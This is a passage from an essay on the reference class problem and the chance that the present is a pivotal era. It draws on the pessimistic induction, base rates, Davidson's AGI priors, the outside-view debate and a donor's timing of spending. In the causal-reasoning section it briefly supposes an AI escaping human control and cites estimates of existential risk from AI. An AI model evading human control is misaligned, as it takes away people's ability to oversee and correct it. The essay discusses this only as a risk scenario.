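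The probability that the present is pivotal depends on the reference class. It has one value given that an era is a human generation, another given that people thought the era pivotal, and another given that the era faced a transformative technology. All three values can be correct at once, just as Paris can be both 340 km from London and 880 km from Berlin. This removes one form of the puzzle, because there is no single true probability that the different classes measure well or badly.

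Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which conditional probability should guide us. A donor deciding whether to spend her money this year can't act on all of them. In principle, she should use the probability given everything she knows about the present, but no past era shared all those features, so there is no historical frequency from which to estimate it.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that choosing an interpretation of probability doesn't solve the problem of judging individual cases, since we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief. So a sceptic and a believer could both accept Hájek's view, agree about all the conditional probabilities and still disagree about whether the present is pivotal.

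### Why more predictions do not help here

Roth and Tolbert's method of settling disagreements works only for those who make many predictions, such as a hospital predicting which patients will soon be readmitted. Suppose the hospital has two models that disagree about 1,000 patients, with one giving each patient a 30% chance of readmission and the other 10%. The hospital can wait and count how many return. If 280 do, the second model was badly wrong about this group, and if 100 do, the first was. If 200 do, both were wrong by ten percentage points.

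The hospital then corrects whichever model was wrong and looks for another group of patients on whom the two disagree. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error. This error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example, which starts with fairly accurate models, about 34,000 patients are enough to bring the forecasts within five percentage points of each other for 95% of cases.

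We can't do this for eras. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, less than a tenth of the number in that example, and we don't know which of them were pivotal. Even if we did, the method wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the cases are random draws from the population we want to predict, and past centuries aren't random draws from a population that includes the present. The guarantee also allows the two models to give different predictions for 5% of cases, and an era as unusual as ours could easily be one of them.

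We also can't turn the present into many cases by asking about each country or technology separately. If an engineered disease killed everybody, it would settle the question for every country at once, so 200 countries wouldn't give us 200 independent tests. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but that record doesn't show which past eras to count.

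The single outcome may not help much either. Suppose one class gives a 9% chance that the present is pivotal and another gives 0.1%. If the present turns out not to be pivotal, which is likely on both estimates, the result favours the second class by a Bayes factor of only 1.1. The result would be strong evidence only if the present turned out to be pivotal, in which case it would favour the first class by a factor of 90.

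### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have spent decades on an argument with the same structure, called the *pessimistic induction*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains, many past theories were successful for a time and later turned out to be false, so some philosophers conclude that we can't be confident in today's successful theories either. Their opponents, scientific realists, think a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. A successful theory corresponds to an era that seems pivotal, and a true theory corresponds to one that is pivotal.

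In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed twelve successful theories that scientists had abandoned, including the crystal spheres of medieval astronomy, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the ether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. He thought that for every successful past theory that still seemed to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that did not. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) restates this as 6 in 7 successful theories being false.

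They then show why the fraction doesn't prove what it seems to. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. In a group where half the people were ill, about 95% of the positive results would be correct. The test is equally good in both groups, and only the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease, has changed. Somebody who saw only the list of 51 people might wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

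Similarly, most successful theories of the past may have been false because success is a poor sign of truth, or because true theories used to be rare. We can't tell which from Laudan's list. A realist can say that success is a good sign of truth and that scientists now have more true theories to choose from.

*Pessimism, Base Rates and the No-Virtue-Coincidence Argument* (Schindler 2018) treats the base rate as a more fundamental concern than the pessimistic induction. The same seems true of eras, since adding another failed prophet to the list changes the conclusion much less than moving the prior from MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 to Ord's 1 in 40.

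The point about base rates applies fully here too. Suppose that people raise an alarm in every pivotal era and in 10% of ordinary ones. If 1 era in 61 is pivotal, 6 in 7 alarms (about 86%) will be false, as in Laudan's estimate. If 1 era in 4 is pivotal, only about 23% will be false, even though people's judgement is equally good in both cases. A long list of false alarms therefore doesn't show that people are bad at recognising pivotal eras.

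But a believer in the hinge of history can't simply assume that pivotal eras are more common now. Magnus and Callender put a dilemma to realists that also applies here. If we have independent grounds for thinking that pivotal eras are now common, we hardly need the argument from how pivotal the present seems. Otherwise, the argument rests on an assumption that sceptics reject.

Their warning about samples also applies to eras. If we pour half the balls from one urn into another and draw only from the second, even fair draws are evidence about the first only if both urns have the same mix of colours. All our cases come from the past, so even a random sample of past eras would leave open whether the past is representative. Magnus and Callender also doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Eras raise the same problem, since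 the Reformation could be counted as one era or several.

### Weighting history by scientific work

Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, replies to Laudan by measuring the past by the amount of scientific work done instead of by years. The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. Fahrbach estimates that at least 95% of all scientific work dates from after 1915, and at least 80% from after 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so the list covers only about the first 5% of scientific work. Since then, Fahrbach argues, the most successful theories have been stable. His examples include evolution, the periodic table and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases.

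Fahrbach also extrapolates from the older cases. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million papers. That is more than one change per million papers. Scientists were publishing over 6 million papers a year when he wrote, so at that rate we should have expected at least six such revolutions a year, but nothing like that was happening.

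Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that replies like this tacitly give the present a privileged position. The objection is strong, because steady exponential growth looks the same from every date. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date about 94% of all the work so far was done in the previous 80 years. A physicist in 1900 could have said that the ether had survived nearly all the scientific work ever done, since physicists had widely accepted wave theories of light from about the 1820s. Five years later, Einstein published a theory that did not require the ether. Fahrbach can answer that today's best theories have passed far more tests in absolute terms. That is true, but nobody knows how many tests are enough.

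Weighting by scientific work would make an enormous difference to our three classes. Suppose we want to know when somebody will first discover a technology that could end civilisation or permanently set its course, and that nobody has done so yet. If research doubles every 20 years, the next 20 years will contain as much of it as all of history so far. Measured this way, the rule of succession gives about a 1 in 2 chance of such a discovery within 20 years. Measured in centuries, it gives about 1 in 15,000. (Someone who thinks nuclear weapons already meet the description can't use either figure.)

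But Fahrbach's reason for the weighting doesn't apply to eras. He weights periods by scientific work because more work means more chances to find evidence against a theory. A century of chemistry experiments tests the periodic table but not whether 1850 was a pivotal year. To justify the weighting for eras, we would have to assume that each unit of research is equally likely to produce a decisive technology. That assumption is somewhat plausible, but it is a theory of what makes eras pivotal, and someone who worries that a new religion could make an era pivotal has no reason to accept it.

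His optimistic conclusion doesn't transfer either, because he can point to many successful theories that have lasted for decades, while we have no comparable list of eras that seemed pivotal and have been shown to be pivotal.

A common realist reply partly applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many realists find substantial continuity between old and new theories, so an abandoned theory may have been right about a good deal. Some false alarms, such as that of the early Christians, were partly right in the same way.

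Survival bias affects only the class of eras, since scientists survive when their theories fail. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that a second effect cancels this bias, because long survival is also evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Overall, he finds the historical record a reliable guide to how often such events happen.

Magnus and Callender would rather drop sweeping arguments about all successful theories and argue about particular ones. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of experiments such as those Jean Perrin reported in 1908, not because theories about atoms usually turn out to be true. Their approach only partly applies to the question of a pivotal present, because we can examine what is distinctive about the present without choosing any class of eras, but no one can run an experiment to find out whether it is pivotal.

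### A defensible choice and a uniquely correct one

A choice of class is *defensible* if someone can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the answer it produces, and if they hold the present to the same standard as the past. It is *uniquely correct* if every well-informed person who reasoned properly would have to make it. None of the rules gives a uniquely correct class of eras. Following Reichenbach's rule leaves too few cases, nobody can verify that a class meets Salmon's, and people with different theories of history will disagree about causes.

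The rules still exclude some choices. Anyone who knows that Alfred was a Boy Scout and that nearly all the Scouts paid can't defend treating him as an ordinary spectator. For the same reason, someone who thinks nuclear weapons greatly increased the danger of extinction can't defend using the bare frequency for all past centuries as the chance for this one. Estimating the chance of an economic transformation from a list of only transformations is also indefensible, as is removing the Marxists from a list because their prediction failed.

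The rules allow several reference classes. One person might estimate the chance that AI will change world growth from the 24 general-purpose technologies and get 12%. Another might count doublings of the world economy, using Hanson's figures, and get about 40% by 2100. Neither has made a mistake, so each can call their own estimate reasonable but can't claim that history shows the other to be wrong.

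No choice of reference class is uniquely correct, but sometimes that doesn't matter. In the earlier example with ten false alarms, the size of the class hardly affected the posterior as long as the prior came from the same list. With a fixed prior, the size mattered a great deal, so anyone who used only one class would need to explain why.

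## Combining several classes, or reasoning from causes instead

Someone who finds several reference classes defensible can take an estimate from each and combine them. Or she can stop counting past eras and ask what would make an era pivotal.

### Averaging over classes

The simplest way to combine estimates is to take a weighted average. Suppose, for illustration, that the three classes give the figures below and that we trust the widest class most.

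| Class | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past generations | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Eras that believed themselves pivotal | 8% | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Eras that faced a transformative technology | 30% | 0.2 | 6% |
| Average | | | about 8.5% |

About 70% of the average comes from the technology class, even though it has the least weight. The class of all generations has half the total weight, but cutting its estimate from 0.1% to one in a million would lower the average by only 0.05 percentage points. Moving half of the technology class's weight to the class of all generations would lower the average to 5.5%. So a sceptic who averages this way should argue about the technology class's weight rather than about how rare pivotal centuries are in general.

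If we average the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters do, the lowest estimate matters most. The same estimates and weights then give 1.3%, and lowering the 0.1% estimate to one in a million reduces the result to about 0.04%.

The ordinary average makes sense if exactly one class is right and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one. But on Hájek's view, all three estimates can be correct answers to different questions, and then the probability given everything we know need not lie between them. In the rodeo example, the three classes gave chances of between 10% and 99% that Alfred had sneaked in, but the original numbers implied that he must have paid, so the chance was actually zero, which is lower than any average of the three.

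The answer can also be higher than all the individual estimates. In the table, an era's odds of being pivotal rise about 87-fold from the 0.1% base if its people believe it is pivotal, and about 428-fold if it faces a transformative technology. If these were independent signs, an era with both would have a 97% chance of being pivotal. That is surely too high, since people often believe their era is pivotal because of its technology. But it shows that averaging the estimates also assumes something about how the classes are related.

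The weights also need a justification. A natural one is how well each class would have predicted earlier eras, but the nuclear era is the only clear past case that belongs to all three, and we don't know whether it was pivotal. If it wasn't, the classes gave that outcome probabilities of 99.9%, 92% and 70%. Multiplying the weights by these figures and rescaling them lowers the average to about 7%. If it was pivotal, the technology class's weight rises to 0.71 and the average to about 24%. A fair test would also require estimating each class's probability without the nuclear era, which would leave no past cases of a technology that could end civilisation.

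### Davidson's method

Davidson (2021) used several classes more carefully in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He tried to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed, not whether the present is pivotal. He defines AGI as computers that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

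Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. In the model, as Epoch AI summarizes it, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

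He therefore looks for a more sensible first-year chance. AGI belongs to several classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He asks what first-year chance would be reasonable for each class in general. He uses the classes together to rule out extreme values, without declaring any one of them correct, and settles on a range between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A value of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

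He does average at a later stage. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%. In his central calculation, he gives each of these three versions a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that made the failures so far look surprising. The result is about 8%, and other plausible inputs give 1% to 18%. He says he set the initial weights by intuition.

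Using several classes to limit one input seems better than averaging their final answers, because people who disagree about the final answer may still agree that some inputs are too extreme. But Davidson had 64 years of unambiguous failures, and we have no such list for pivotal eras. Even with those failures, he notes, an estimate below about 5% would have to come mainly from an expectation, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Very low estimates of the probability that the present is pivotal depend on the prior in much the same way.

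### The dispute over the outside view

Taking the *outside view* means judging a case by its class instead of its details. The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. They expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that roughly 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

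In October 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether this method works for unprecedented events. Hanson thought it did, and suggested collecting past cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing like it had ever happened, then checking how many of the events occurred and how soon. One could refine the estimate using other features of the predictions.

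Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that one can't do this. Kahneman's colleague had an obvious class to use, other curriculum teams, but Hanson had chosen his with a good idea of what he would find in it. No existing source lists the cases, so whoever collects them must decide what counts, and will more easily remember cases that support their thesis. Yudkowsky called such comparisons analogies, even when they are presented as statistics.

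Hanson's class would suit the false-alarm argument quite well, since it includes both predictions that came true and predictions that failed. We could also reduce the bias by fixing the criteria in advance and giving the search to someone who doesn't know its purpose. But nobody has assembled the list, so for now Yudkowsky's objection stands.

The user taw on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, took the outside view much further. He put belief in an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) contrasts this with Hanson's class of sudden increases in growth, of which Hanson counted perhaps four, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. An intelligence explosion therefore looks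 like a delusion in taw's class and like the next item in a series in Hanson's. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis", a phrase that people later used in the argument about farming and industry.

Taw's class resembles the class of eras that believed themselves pivotal, and has the same weaknesses. A run of failures doesn't make the chance of success zero, as the rule of succession shows. Other users objected that a new world did arrive with the industrial revolution. One reply put taw's own scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, a class with an equally poor record.

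Hanson's class is also open to criticism. In IEEE Spectrum, he concedes that his theory is less reliable and testable than one in physics, but says that economists often offer insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations. That may be true of a new tax or a new kind of auction, where economists have a well-tested theory of how people respond. It is much less clear that they have one for a change comparable to the appearance of animal brains.

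Yudkowsky later suggested that we shouldn't claim the outside view if our case differs more from the past cases than they differ from one another. The early Christians, John Adams and the Marxists differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from today's AI researchers, so the present arguably passes this test. But it passes only because the class is so mixed, and a frequency from such a mixed class is weak evidence, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for relying on the outside view.

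In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed dropping the term altogether. He listed eight things that people called the outside view, including reference classes, extrapolated trends, expert surveys, corrections for bias, and a general distrust of anything weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other uses gained undeserved credibility from research that mostly supports reference classes. He also objected to forecasters who apply several methods and combine the results with weights chosen by intuition, as if studies of forecasting had recommended this. This criticism also applies to our average of 8.5%.

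One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word, and that people should ask each other what they mean. Another commenter found it helpful to keep separate names for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo thought the advice to ask was sensible but still recommended abandoning the word.

The milder advice is enough here. In 2019 MacAskill defended what he called outside-view longtermism by combining at least four arguments: a prior that treats us as random members of humanity, a trend since 1600, a list of times that might have seemed pivotal, and a suspicion that people exaggerate the importance of their own time. Only the list is a reference class of past eras in Kahneman's sense, and its entries have no agreed outcomes. Kahneman's curriculum therefore gives little support to any of the four.

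### Asking what would make an era pivotal

We can also set the classes aside and reason from causes. The present is pivotal only if something could happen soon that would have lasting effects on most of the future, and if people's decisions can affect it. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would meet only the first condition.

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that AI able to take over its own improvement arrives this century, a 30% chance that its arrival would then have permanent effects, and a 50% chance that people could choose between those effects. Multiplying these gives 7.5%. Someone who answers 10% to each question gets 0.1%. All these numbers are guesses, and the calculation leaves out other routes to a pivotal century, such as engineered diseases. But the two people can see which steps they disagree about, and evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is relevant to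 one of them. They would have much less to discuss if one preferred taw's reference class and the other preferred Hanson's.

Causal reasoning also helps us tell which unusual features matter. MacAskill points out, for example, that living on a single planet may add little to the danger. An AI that escaped human control could reach a second planet too. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent and bad, at about one in six, and he attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to AI of this kind.

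In a 2021 series of essays on why this could be the most important century, Holden Karnofsky argued that rapid growth and our early place in what could be a galaxy-wide civilisation already give us good reason to think we live in an extraordinary time, before we look at any forecast about AI. He was responding to the common feeling that so extraordinary a claim about this century needs extraordinary evidence. On his argument, someone assessing the claim should not have to start from the odds for a century picked at random.

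Ordinary observations can overcome very low priors, even without a randomised trial. Suppose you are in one of a city's 10,000 buildings. The prior that it is the tallest is 1 in 10,000. You then notice that it has 60 floors, which only ten buildings in the city have. The chance rises to 1 in 10, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1,100.

But the number of floors is closely tied to height, while the link between growth and influence is uncertain. MacAskill accepts a modest version of it. He says that if you think it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to our being among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 0.1% for this one. Getting from 0.1% to 10% takes a further Bayes factor of about 111, far less than the 10 million he asks for when he starts from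 a prior of 1 in 100 million.

Even so, MacAskill doubts that the existing arguments are strong enough. He calls them merely informal. They generally aren't based on data, because they concern future events. Most don't extrapolate a trend, and they don't rely on well-understood mechanisms, such as those behind an eclipse. Few outside critics had examined them in depth when he wrote. Some of these complaints have weakened since 2020, because researchers now measure how fast AI improves and how much it helps AI research. But the step from those measurements to effects that last for millions of years is still just as informal.

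Each step of an informal argument can look convincing even if the conclusion is false. Suppose one ordinary era in 20 produces a causal argument as persuasive as today's. The Bayes factor then can't be higher than 20, so the argument can raise a prior of 0.1% to only about 2%. To reach a posterior of 10%, at most one ordinary era in 111 could produce such an argument.

To estimate that rate, we have to look at past arguments of the same kind, such as Marx's theory of capitalism or Russell's 1951 prediction about how the century would end. So causal reasoning doesn't get rid of the reference class problem, but it does improve the class, because the arguments we count have a stated mechanism. We can often find the step where such an argument failed and check whether today's argument depends on a similar step.

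### Acting on a small chance

A donor may not need a high probability that the present is pivotal before acting. In the discussion of MacAskill's 2019 post, Gregory Lewis, who works on preventing engineered pandemics, pointed out that even people at a real hinge of history might have no good reason to believe it, because the prior is so low and their evidence would probably be weak. If they saved their money until they were sure, they might never spend it. He also doubted that later generations would ever learn to recognise a hinge.

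Lewis therefore suggested saving for times when there is some indication, though not a decisive one, that the pivotal moment has come. Suppose the prior probability for any one decade is one in a million, and the evidence now raises it to 1%. If we don't expect it to be that high again for a thousand years, he wrote, perhaps we should drop everything and work on the problem now, even though there is a 99% chance that the moment hasn't come.

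If returns to spending in any period are logarithmic, as Carl Shulman assumed in an example in the same discussion, each doubling of the money spent in a decade adds the same amount of good. The best plan is then to divide today's fund among the decades in proportion to their chances of being pivotal. The interest rate doesn't affect this division, because interest doubles a small sum as quickly as a large one.

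| Chance for this decade | Chance for each of the next 99 | Share of the fund to spend now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

The chance for this decade is the same in every row, but the right share to spend now ranges from nearly everything to almost nothing, depending on how rare such a warning is. If people can't keep a fund safe for centuries, as Lewis and others suspected, they should spend more now in every case. MacAskill thought that many projects also have fixed costs, which would favour spending larger amounts at a time.

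MacAskill agreed that Lewis's advice made sense given those probabilities. But he struggled to imagine a realistic situation in which he gave this decade a 1% chance and was confident that *every* one of the next 99 decades had a much lower chance. This is a good reply if the warning comes from a lasting danger. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for eight decades, and someone who spent everything in the 1950s because of them would have had nothing left for the 1980s.

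This reply is weaker if the warning comes from a change that can happen only once. If AI either transforms the world within a few decades or turns out to be an ordinary technology, the chance may well be much lower afterwards, though another technology could raise it again. MacAskill's more recent argument that the next five or ten years are special relies on a one-off change like this, close to the situation he found hard to imagine in 2019.
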